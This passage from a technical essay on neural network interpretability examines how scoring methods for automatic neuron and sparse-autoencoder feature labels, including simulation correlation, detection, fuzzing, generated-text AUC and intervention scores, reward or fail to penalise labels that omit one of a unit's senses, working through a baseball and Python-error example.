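|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at strength 10 | 200 at strength 4 | 80% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 500 at strength 10 | 500 at strength 3 | 50% | 92% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 800 at strength 4 | 200 at strength 10 | 80% | 39% | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The exact correlations for a million passages differ from these approximations by less than 0.001.

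"Baseball" covers four fifths of the firing in both the top and bottom rows, yet it scores 0.98 in one and 0.62 in the other. In the middle row it misses half of the firing and still scores 0.96. A missing sense barely lowers the score if it is weak and lowers it a great deal if it is strong, so the score doesn't measure coverage. Squaring the score gives the share of squared activation that the label covers, but only under these assumptions. Converting that to the share of firing texts requires knowing how strong the missing sense is, and therefore already knowing that the label misses it.

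The score can also favour the less common sense. In the bottom row, a label that mentions only Python errors scores 0.78, higher than "baseball", even though it covers only a fifth of the firing. Someone using this score to choose between two one-sense labels would pick the one for the sense with the strongest activations instead of the most common sense.

The last column is more worrying because the complete label scores *lower* than "baseball" in the first two rows. The complete label correctly identifies which passages activate the unit, but it doesn't specify that Python passages activate it only weakly, so the simulator predicts too much activation for them. These errors lower the score more than leaving Python out altogether. With 800 baseball passages and 200 Python passages, adding Python to the label raises the score only if the unit fires on Python at more than 47% of its strength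 on baseball. With an even split, the threshold is 41%. A label such as "baseball, and weakly Python error messages" would let an error-free simulator predict both strengths correctly and score 1, but explainers would have to write labels like that.

This doesn't contradict the tests in which Pearson correlation nearly always fell when labels were deleted. Those tests deleted labels mostly at random, so the deleted inputs were on average as strong as the ones that remained, whereas the deleted inputs in the table are the weak ones.

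Weighting by squared activation can make sense because weak activations are often noise and a unit usually affects the rest of the network more when it fires strongly. Someone who wants to predict most of the unit's variation can reasonably care less about a meaning that activates it only weakly. But the weighting is wrong for someone who wants to list the kinds of text that make the unit fire, for example to find out whether a "baseball" unit will also react to program logs.

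Real activations and simulators violate both assumptions. If half of the baseball passages have strength 5 and half have strength 15, a simulator that predicts one number for all of them scores at most 0.89, even for a unit with no second sense. An on-off unit whose label misses a fifth of the firing gets the same score. The simulator's mistakes lower the score further. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70b, so part of any shortfall comes from the simulator. A score of 0.62 could come from a strong missing sense, a variable unit, a weak simulator or a combination of these.

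### An audit of labels that scored at least 0.8

The best evidence on how complete high-scoring labels are comes from the audit by Huang and colleagues, who found an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. They randomly sampled their 300 neurons from about 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so these were among the best labels the method had produced.

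Huang and colleagues treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all the texts that fit the label and on no others. They tested for false positives with sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from each label, and for false negatives with activating texts from the corpus. They checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 handled labels about spelling badly, so for those they used a program to decide which texts fit.

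The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real labels contain information. But among the 300, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is partly expected, because the simulation scores all lie between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide any relationship. Still, picking the highest scores from an already good batch doesn't give better labels by this measure.

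Recall is the relevant figure for missing senses. Huang and colleagues read 100 labels with false negatives to see what the labels had left out. In most cases, the neuron was firing on texts that were unrelated to the label but shared a coherent concept, as would be expected if the label missed one of the neuron's senses. Huang and colleagues give no exact count of these cases.

In at least six cases the error was of a different kind: the neuron fired on the opposite of what the label described. One such neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", so the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as a pandemic with a negligible impact and one with a drastic impact. The neuron responded about equally to both. A label about the size of a change would have covered everything, so this neuron is better described as having one sense and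 too narrow a label.

The "days of the week" neuron is harder to classify. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the day names it didn't fire on had no "on" before them. Perhaps it tracks a grammatical pattern that days of the week often fit. In that case the label is both too narrow and too broad, and adding "internet platforms" as a second meaning would not fix it.

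Recall measures how much of a neuron's firing the label covers, so a recall of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of each neuron's senses were missing. Recall also falls when a label describes a single sense too narrowly, and it counts every activation above zero as firing. It also depends on how generously a judge reads the label. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't obvious whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only toppings.

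The precision of 0.64 is evidence about a separate fault, which is that labels can be too broad. One neuron with the label "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro but not on 2003 in another sentence. Labels about the form of words had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. OpenAI already knew about the problem, and the contributions list in its paper credits Leo Gao with noticing it first.

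The squared-activation formula helps explain how such labels could score above 0.8. A label that misses half of the texts that activate a neuron still scores 0.8 if those texts activate it three quarters as strongly as the texts the label covers. A label whose only fault is low recall can therefore score high, even on random text. A high score is much harder to explain when precision is also low. If a simulator predicts the same strength for every text that fits the label, false alarms multiply the score by the square root of precision, which is 0.8 for a precision of 0.64. Both faults together would lower the score to about 0.64. This estimate is rough because it uses averages and a precision measured on specially written sentences, but it suggests that some of the errors did not show up in the test excerpts.

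Huang and colleagues show how an incorrect label can get a perfect simulation score. Their example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of both years. The simulation score uses five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

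Oikarinen and colleagues later gave the same explanation in more general terms. They argued that oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall, which is why labels with very high scores could have low F1. EleutherAI also describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall.

That accounts for the over-broad labels better than for the missing senses. A score that behaves like recall should fall when a label misses half of the neuron's firing. The score probably behaves like recall only on the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, and the missing senses were probably too weak or too rare to appear among those top excerpts. The audit didn't measure how strongly the neuron fired on the missed texts, so this is a guess.

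### The causal test

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons as the labels suggest. They explain the method with an imagined task in which the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers would record a neuron's activation on the prompt with 2000 and insert it while the model processes the prompt with 2023. If the neuron encodes the year, the model should then answer 2001. They call this swap an interchange intervention.

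They ran such tests for six common concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plural endings. About 80,000 of the labels, or 27%, mention one of these concepts. Each concept had two tasks that the model could do without error, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Because information in these layers is usually spread over many neurons, the researchers swapped groups as well as single neurons. They ranked neurons by the simulation scores of labels that named the concept, swapped between the top 1% and all of them, and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

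Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. The labels beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations best matched the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted.

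This result is weak evidence about missing senses, because every task concerned a sense that the label did mention. A neuron for numbers and cooking could pass or fail the number task whether or not its label included cooking. The result is more relevant to the sense that the label gets right, since it shows that a neuron can fire on numbers and have a high-scoring label about numbers without contributing much to how the model handles them. The difficulty of seeing one neuron's contribution when hundreds share the work is unlikely to explain this, because neurons chosen by matching activations were tested in groups of the same size and did much better.

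## Detection and fuzzing

Simulation correlation gives little weight to a sense that activates the unit weakly. Paulo and colleagues (posted 2024, published 2025) described two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer decides which excerpts make the unit fire. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that make the unit fire.

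### What the scorer sees and answers

For one label, the tests go roughly as follows.

1. The researchers take 100 excerpts on which the unit fires and 100 on which it doesn't. They rank the activating excerpts by strength and draw ten from each tenth, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.
2. The scorer reads the label and five shuffled excerpts at a time. In detection, the excerpts are plain text, and the scorer answers 1 for each excerpt that has the property in the label and 0 for the rest.
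3. In fuzzing, brackets surround some of the tokens. In a correct example these are the tokens on which the unit fired, and in an incorrect one they are other tokens. The scorer answers 1 only if every bracketed token fits the label.
4. The score is the share of right answers. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, this is the same as balanced accuracy, and guessing gives about 0.5.

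Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier because sparse-autoencoder features are silent on nearly all text. They argue that a predictor with only two outputs, zero and the feature's average strength when it fires, could capture most of the variance. For a rare unit whose non-zero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the share it captures is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2},$$

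so the argument holds if $s$ is smaller than $m$.

Detection ignores activation strength, which makes a large difference when a label omits a weak sense. For the unit that fires on 500 baseball passages at strength 10 and on 500 Python passages at strength 3, simulation correlation gives "baseball" 0.96 and the complete label 0.88. Detection with an error-free scorer gives "baseball" 0.75 and the complete label 1.

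Paulo and colleagues also propose two tests without yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts an excerpt after reading the label than after reading the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers, then measures how similar each excerpt is to the label. Both scores are AUCs, which give the chance that an activating excerpt ranks above a non-activating one. If excerpts from a missing sense look no more relevant to the label than random text does, they rank above the random text half the time, and a one-sense label gets the same score as in detection. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but neither score agrees well with human ratings.

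### What a one-sense label scores

A random sample of 100 excerpts that activate the running unit contains about 80 on baseball and 20 with Python errors. Given the label "baseball", an error-free scorer accepts the 80, wrongly rejects the 20 and correctly rejects the 100 non-activating excerpts. It gets 180 of 200 right, so the score is 0.90. If a label covers a share $w$ of the activating texts and fits none of the others,

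$$\text{detection score} = \frac{1+w}{2}.$$

A label can miss half of a neuron's firing and still score 0.75. Because guessing scores 0.5, each percentage point of missed firing lowers the score by only 0.005.

Paulo and colleagues report medians close to that figure for ordinary labels. The last column of the table, calculated by inverting the formula, shows how much of the firing the median label would cover if missed firing were the only source of error.

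| Labels | Median fuzzing | Median detection | Middle half of detection scores | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9b neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9b, autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9b, autoencoder with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 | 48% |
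| Llama 3.1 8b, autoencoder with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 | 66% |

A typical label's score can be low even if the label doesn't leave out half of its feature's meanings. The scorer makes mistakes, and a tenth of the activating excerpts come from the weakest activations, which are often noise. Even labels that a person wrote for 100 features had a median detection score of only 0.74. But the one-sense label "baseball", at 0.90, would score higher than more than three quarters of the labels for the larger Gemma autoencoder, so someone who looked for incomplete labels among the lowest scores would miss it.

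A low score is also a poor sign that a unit has several senses. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) sets out conditions that any practical measure of polysemanticity should meet, and finds that automatic label scores do worse than much simpler measures. This fits the scoring formula, because a unit with five senses gets a perfect score if its label names all five.

### The buffer feature and the food feature

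Paulo and colleagues give one example in which the missing sense clearly lowers the score. The feature's label from top examples mentioned only buffers, while its label from the wider sample added "buff, buffs, or Buffy".

The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the scorer handled the non-activating excerpts equally well both times, it correctly classified about 38 more of the 100 activating excerpts in detection when given the wider label. The uses missing from the narrow label are evidently a large part of what the feature responds to. Yet the narrow label's detection score is the median for features of that autoencoder, so its flaw shows only in comparison with a better label.

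For the food feature, by contrast, the label from top examples scored higher. It described food, meals and leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The label from the wider sample described words near prepositions and articles, and scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random label.

The muddled label "covers" the food texts in the sense that they contain prepositions and articles, but so does nearly all other English text. If the scorer also accepts a share $f$ of the non-activating excerpts, the detection score becomes

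$$\frac{1+w-f}{2},$$

which is 0.5 whenever $f$ equals $w$. A label can't do well by being true of everything.

Across the features in the experiment, the source of the examples made much less difference than in these two cases. Labels written from top examples had a median detection score of 0.72, and labels from wider samples had 0.74. The median fuzzing scores were 0.73 for labels from top examples and 0.76 to 0.77 for labels from wider samples. On embedding scoring, labels from top examples scored higher. Perhaps few features have a second sense as common as "buff", or perhaps the wider sample gains about as much from covering new senses as it loses from making labels less clear, but the medians can't distinguish between these explanations.

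### Tokens and contexts

Detection and fuzzing usually agree. Over 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Fuzzing correlated about as strongly with simulation (0.75), because both depend on picking out the right tokens. Detection correlated less with simulation (0.44) than with embedding scoring (0.71), which also treats each excerpt as a whole.

Feature 2 of layer 8 in the larger Gemma autoencoder scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone, and the feature mostly fired on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". With "is" in brackets, the scorer could easily see that it was a linking verb. Without the brackets, it rejected excerpts that activated the feature and accepted others that didn't, including one about a neuroscientist's research. Most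 English excerpts contain a verb of this kind, so the label was enough to judge a bracketed token but not to identify which excerpts activated the feature.

Feature 281 of the same layer shows that fuzzing can also be too easy. Its label, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer only had to tell bracketed web addresses from other bracketed words.

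Neither gap is evidence of a missing sense. A scorer that takes the label "baseball" literally would reject a Python error with or without brackets around it, so both scores would fall to 0.90. A large gap is usually better evidence of how the label describes tokens and their context.

Fuzzing may be more forgiving than detection, though this is an inference from the wording of the prompts, not a measured effect. The detection prompt leaves open whether an excerpt has the property in the label. The fuzzing prompt introduces the excerpts as "text that contain this feature", then warns that some of the marks may be wrong. If the label is "baseball" and the excerpt has "TypeError" in brackets, the prompt implies that the excerpt does involve baseball, so the scorer may interpret the label more loosely and accept the token.

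The worked examples in the prompt could also make the scorer more lenient. They use a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and count bracketed mentions of running backs, tackles and guards as correct. A scorer that learns from these examples may accept meanings close to the one the label emphasises, though probably not unrelated ones.

Leniency hides a missing sense only if it is selective. Suppose the scorer accepts a share $u$ of the correctly marked excerpts from the missing sense and a share $v$ of the wrongly marked excerpts. Then

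$$\text{fuzzing score} = \frac{w+(1-w)u+1-v}{2}.$$

If the scorer accepts half of the correctly marked Python errors but no wrong marks, the score for "baseball" rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If it accepts half of the wrong marks too, the score drops to 0.70. The scorer could plausibly accept correct marks more often than wrong ones, because "TypeError" in brackets looks deliberate and "of" in brackets looks like a mistake.

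The evidence that fuzzing is selectively lenient is thin and mixed. When EleutherAI looked through examples from an early version of the tests, detection and fuzzing largely agreed on activating text, which counts against the idea. The scorer was also very bad at recognising wrong marks, which suggests that it was too lenient in general. For the buffer feature, leaving "buff" out of the label lowered the fuzzing score by 0.15 and the detection score by 0.19. Selective leniency would produce that pattern, but this is only one feature and the difference is small.

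Human ratings correlate best with fuzzing scores (rank correlation 0.69), followed by detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding scores (0.32). But these ratings are a weak check on whether a label covers all of a neuron's meanings, because Paulo and colleagues averaged them over as few as five texts per label, and a sample that small can easily leave out a meaning.

Fuzzing was much less reliable than detection when van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, they varied one part of the procedure at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. When they changed only the wording of the labels, that share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection in the two language models they studied, but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A score that changes when the label is reworded is a poor guide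 to which meanings the label includes. Detection was the most stable of their four metrics overall, but its share fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new activating examples. Their version of detection used only top-activating texts, so tests that sample the whole range may be steadier. Still, "baseball" scores only 0.10 lower for its missing sense, and a difference of that size between two labels could easily come from which examples were drawn.

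### Random negatives and harder ones

Researchers call the non-activating texts in a test negatives, and usually choose them at random. Paulo and colleagues say that including negatives lets detection measure precision as well as recall. Detection measures precision badly when the negatives are random. The vague label "sport or computing" has a precision of only 0.2, but its 4,000 false positives are spread among 999,000 non-activating passages. A test with 100 random negatives contains 0.4 false positives on average, and about two tests in three contain none. In those tests the vague label gets a perfect score, the same as the complete label and higher than "baseball".

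Both Paulo and colleagues and EleutherAI acknowledge that detection scoring can favor over-broad labels. For example, one feature fires on "stop" only after a word like "don't". Few random excerpts contain "stop" at all, so the over-broad label "stop" would score close to 1. A label that named only one of two equally common phrases that activate a feature would score 0.75. Revising labels to raise the detection score will therefore tend to replace one-sense labels with over-broad ones, and may never produce a complete label.

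The remedy is to use negatives that resemble the activating texts. If all 100 negatives in the running example were about other sports or other computing topics, the score for "sport or computing" would fall to 0.50, while "baseball" would stay at 0.90 and the complete label at 1. Harder negatives lower the scores of vague labels, but with yes-or-no answers and an error-free scorer they don't change the penalty for a missing sense, because that penalty comes entirely from the activating texts.

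In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) criticize labels for being too broad and for ignoring polysemanticity. They look for negative sentences close to the activating ones, and report that these expose wrong labels more effectively. By the arithmetic above, close negatives address the excessive breadth. Addressing polysemanticity requires activating texts from every sense and labels that can describe several senses, and Ma and colleagues propose a label format with separate components.

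Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how harder negatives affect the scores of ordinary features. For 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models, they ran detection once with random negatives and once with texts on which the feature was silent but a similar feature fired. They had one model write the labels and another score them, then swapped the roles. The average AUC for a model's features was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random negatives and between 0.64 and 0.71 with the harder ones. It fell for all eight language models in both arrangements.

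Labels that are too broad, or scorers that miss fine distinctions, probably explain much of the fall. But a missing sense can also lower an AUC more when the negatives are hard, which doesn't happen with balanced accuracy. Suppose the label is "baseball" and the negatives are about cricket. A scorer that gives degrees of confidence will rank baseball first, cricket second and Python errors last. The Python errors then rank below all the negatives instead of tying with them, and the AUC for "baseball" drops from 0.90 to 0.80.

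Hard negatives can also favour a one-sense label if the scorer wrongly accepts too many of them. Suppose half of the negatives resemble baseball texts and half resemble Python errors, and the scorer accepts 40% of the negatives that resemble any sense the label names. With the complete label, it classifies all the activating texts correctly but only 60% of the negatives, for a score of 0.80. With "baseball", it classifies 80% of the activating texts correctly. It also classifies 80% of the negatives correctly, because it accepts 40% of the baseball half and none of the Python half, so the two labels tie. If the scorer accepted more than 40%, naming the second sense would lower the score.

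A negative example chosen because a neighbouring feature fires on it may also activate the feature being scored, since similar features often fire on the same passages. EleutherAI tried negatives of this kind but left the results in an appendix because it had not properly accounted for the overlap. Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by using only texts on which the feature being scored does not fire.

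### Wrong marks in fuzzing

Fuzzing also needs incorrect examples, which can be made in two ways. EleutherAI's first version put brackets around the wrong tokens in activating excerpts. The other way is to put brackets around tokens in excerpts where the unit doesn't activate. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes this second design in current Delphi and in the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores, where the position and number of the brackets can reveal the answer without the label. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses equal numbers of both kinds.

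A scorer that checks every bracketed token gives "baseball" 0.90 and the complete label 1 in all three designs. Another scorer might ignore the brackets and accept any excerpt on the right topic. The table shows the scores it would give the two labels if both senses were equally strong.

| Incorrect examples | "baseball" | "baseball or Python error messages" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts with the wrong tokens marked | 0.50 | 0.50 |
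| Half of each kind | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Non-activating excerpts with random tokens marked | 0.90 | 1 |

In the top row, the missing sense doesn't lower the score. The scorer wrongly rejects Python errors with correct marks, but it also rejects those with wrong marks for the same bad reason, and these rejections count as correct. EleutherAI's remark that its scorer couldn't recognise wrong marks suggests that this is a realistic worry. The bottom row separates the labels properly, but the brackets no longer affect the scorer's answers, so the test is really detection.

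The designs differ in other ways that affect comparisons. EleutherAI's first version of detection used 50 activating excerpts and 20 random negatives. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection without marks, on excerpts of 21 tokens centred on the strongest activation. The stored Neuronpedia runs for GPT-2 small that Chen examined have 20 activating examples and five negatives. In a random sample of 20 activating examples, "baseball" would miss four Python errors on average, but it would often miss two or six, giving a score of 0.95 or 0.85. Kurochkin and colleagues take up to 64 examples of each kind, but draw the activating ones only from the stronger half of the activations. If the unit fired more weakly on Python errors than on baseball, the test would include none of those errors, and "baseball" would score 1.

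## Scores from generated text and from interventions on the unit

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all use text on which the unit fired, so the test may include passages that match a meaning the label leaves out. For generated-text scores, a model instead writes new texts that fit the label, and researchers check whether the unit fires more on them than on ordinary text. Intervention scores test whether the label describes how changing the unit's activation affects the model's output, rather than what makes the unit fire.

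### Texts written to fit the label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a three-step method that uses generated inputs to score explanations of neurons in image classifiers. *LINE* treats this score as a benchmark.

1. A text-to-image model gets the label as its prompt and makes a set of images, usually 50.
2. The researchers record the neuron's activation on these images and on a control set of natural images, such as the classifier's validation data.
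3. They compare the two sets of activations, using either of two formulas.

Write $a$ for an activation on one of the $n$ control images and $b$ for an activation on one of the $m$ generated images. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\mathbf{1}[a<b], \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if $a$ is smaller than $b$ and 0 otherwise, bars mean averages, and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. MAD, the mean activation difference, shows how far the average generated image lies above the average control image. It has no upper limit.

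The AUC separates correct labels from wrong ones well. For 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, Kopf and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct label and between 0.44 and 0.49 for a random one. The same procedure works for language models if sentences replace the images, as in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*.

For the baseball-and-Python unit, suppose the control set is the whole collection of a million passages and each generated text behaves like a random real passage that fits the label. The last column is the harmonic mean of the AUC and recall on real text.

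| Label | AUC | MAD | Recall on real text | AUC and recall combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" | 0.9995 | 31.6 | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| "Python error messages" | 0.9995 | 31.6 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| "baseball or Python error messages" | 0.9995 | 31.6 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| "sport or computing" | 0.60 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.750 |

The first three labels get identical scores on both AUC and MAD. Every text written for "baseball" makes the unit fire, and nobody writes texts about Python errors to check whether it fires on those too. Even a label that covers only one team's 1927 season could get 0.9995.

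These AUCs count a tie as half a win, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. Using Kopf and colleagues' formula, which gives no credit for ties, would lower the top three scores to 0.999 and the vague label's to 0.20. Ties should be rare for image neurons because their activations are averages over many positions, but a sparse feature is exactly zero on most text. Without credit for ties, a useless label for such a feature would score close to 0 instead of 0.5.

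The vague label scores badly here, although detection with random negatives gives it a nearly perfect score. With a real generator, its score may be higher than the one in the table. A model asked to write about "sport or computing" will probably pick typical examples, and if half of them were about baseball or Python errors, the AUC would be 0.75.

The one-sense label can even get a higher MAD than the complete label. Suppose the unit fires at strength 10 on baseball and at strength 4 on Python errors. "Baseball" then gets a MAD of 34.7, while the complete label gets 24.2 if its texts are split evenly between the two senses. The generator also has more chances to go wrong with the complete label. If the unit fires equally strongly on both senses but responds to only 60% of the generated Python errors, perhaps because they don't look like real ones, the complete label's AUC drops to 0.90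 while "baseball" stays at 0.9995.

Other weaknesses in the generator may also lower a score. Kopf and colleagues found average AUCs of at most 0.65 for labels from the MILAN method, which tends to produce phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". They think the difficulty of generating images of such things probably contributed a good deal to the low scores.

### Adding a measure of recall

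These scores miss senses that the label leaves out because of how they treat the control set. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that only the generated inputs count as having the label's concept, even though some control inputs have it too. A metric such as F1 would count real baseball passages in the control set as errors of the label "baseball". AUC and MAD are not much affected by these unmarked passages, but for the same reason they are not much affected when the label leaves out one of the neuron's senses.

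Taking passages that fit the label out of the control set would help very little. The complete label would score 1, and "baseball" would score 0.9999 because 200 Python passages would remain among the 999,200 controls. In the Missing Labels Test on idealised units, deleting half the labels lowered CoSy's AUC (listed there as "inverse AUC") by 0.17 for a unit that fired on about half of all inputs, and by 0.0003 for a unit as rare as the one in the running example.

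Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated text only for what it tests well, and measuring recall on real text, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit. People rather than a model could judge recall at moderate cost, since they only need to look at inputs that activate the unit. They would have to look at more than the strongest activations, which are often the only ones crowdsourced tests cover, according to *Beyond Top Activations*.

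The control set may contain the missing sense. In a random control set of 50,000 passages, the unit in the running example would fire on about 50, and about ten of those would contain Python errors. Reading the passages that activate the unit would show that the label "baseball" is incomplete and would take almost no extra work, but CoSy's formulas use only the controls' activations.

It is less clear how to combine the two measurements. The harmonic mean of recall and CoSy's AUC passed both label tests on idealised units. On real units, it passed the test for missing labels but failed the test for extra labels on the hidden neurons of one image classifier, where the score fell for 87% of units and passing required 90%.

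Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well scores rank correct labels above wrong ones, and their results give more reason for caution. For an ImageNet classifier's output neurons, the combined score reached 0.889 when they knew which images showed each concept, but only 0.008 when another model judged this. F1 fell much less, from 0.876 to 0.699. Anyone who uses a model to measure recall would therefore do better to pair it with precision than with CoSy's AUC.

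### Changing the unit and reading what the model writes

Huang and colleagues' swapping tests showed that a label can score highly and still explain little of a neuron's effect on the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score directly tests whether a label describes that effect. The researchers raise a feature's activation, and an explainer sees which next tokens become more likely and writes a short label for the change, such as "numbers".

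1. The researchers take 30 prompts from texts on which the feature fires, spread evenly from weak to strong activations. They cut each prompt off at the first token where the feature fires.
2. The language model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a constant added to the feature's activation.
3. A scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation and then a sentence stating that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something. The researchers record how probable the scorer finds the label as the missing words.

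Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an unlikely label has a high surprisal. The score is the average fall in the scorer's surprisal at the label when it reads altered text instead of normal text. For a label $z$, prompts $x$, altered continuations $i$ and normal continuations $g$,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big].$$

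A score of 0 means the alteration makes the label no more likely on average. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the alteration makes the label about 2.7 times as likely, as a geometric mean over prompts.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same in every comparison. With a large enough push, almost any feature would make the model repeat the same few words, and a label for those words would be trivially easy to confirm. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by the KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution lies from another:

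$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{altered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The two distributions are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention. For each feature, the researchers adjust the added constant until $\sigma$ is within 10% of a chosen value. The output then changes by about the same amount for every feature, which is fairer than adding the same constant to each.

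The two baselines were an autoencoder with random weights and a set of real labels shuffled among the features. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, real features scored higher than random ones, especially under stronger interventions, and their own labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores rose in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output, but random features had no interpretable effect even there.

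In the same layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two labels, with the intervention score for one written from the output and the fuzzing score for one written from the texts that activate the feature. The correlation suggests that some features with poor input labels have effects that are easy to describe. It doesn't show that a label good at predicting activations is bad at predicting effects. Early layers had low intervention scores throughout and little correlation with fuzzing scores. Layer 41 also had little correlation, for reasons that are less clear.

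One feature in layer 32 makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation, which can happen in passages on many subjects. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its input label had a detection score of 0.6. If missed firing were the only source of error, that score would mean the label covered a fifth of the activating texts. A researcher might then look for other meanings, but "promotes words about reputation" may describe the feature better than any list of subjects.

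### A label that leaves out an effect

Paulo and colleagues did not test labels from which they had removed one of several effects, so how such a label would score is an inference from their formula.

Suppose that raising a unit's activation produces text about baseball in seven of ten continuations and Python errors in the other three, and that the label names only baseball. Suppose also that the scorer gives "baseball" a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.05 after text about baseball. The natural logarithm of the probability then rises by 3.9 in seven cases and stays the same in three, so the score is 0.7 × 3.9, or about 2.7. If all ten continuations were about baseball, the score would be 3.9.

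The score is proportional to the share of continuations that show the named effect, but the maximum of 3.9 applies only to this label, scorer and strength. Another unit could have a label, "numbers", that fits every altered continuation. If the probability of that label rises from 0.01 to 0.155, its score is also 2.7, even though it leaves out none of its unit's effect and the first label leaves out three tenths. A single score therefore can't be converted into coverage the way an ideal detection score can.

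Even the proportion is approximate. A Python error might make "baseball" less likely than normal text does. If the error halved that probability, the score would fall to 2.5. Every continuation can also contain a little of both subjects, and then all ten might contribute to the label's score.

Comparing two labels for one unit at the same strength is safer. The label "baseball or Python error messages" could gain probability from all ten continuations and would then score higher than "baseball". But the scorer might assign a low probability to the second half of that label after a text about baseball, which would cancel some of the gain. A more thorough check would have a scorer sort the altered continuations by the effect they show and count those that fit no named effect.

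### Senses of the input and effects on the output

A unit's senses are kinds of input that make it fire, while its effects are changes it causes in what the model writes. Oikarinen and colleagues describe these as two functions. The first maps an input to the unit's activation. The second maps the activations of all the units in the layer, including this one, to the model's output. They consider both worth explaining, possibly with different labels, but their tests cover only the first.

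A unit can have more senses than effects, or more effects than senses. The unit in the running example might make the word "error" more likely in both of its senses, since baseball reports count fielding errors. "Promotes the word 'error'" would then fully describe its effect and could get a high intervention score, even though it omits that the unit fires on baseball. Another unit might fire only on baseball but promote players' names in one sentence and game scores in another. The label "baseball" would then cover all of its inputs but only some of its effects. Because other units also shape the output, the same change in one unit can have different effects in different contexts.

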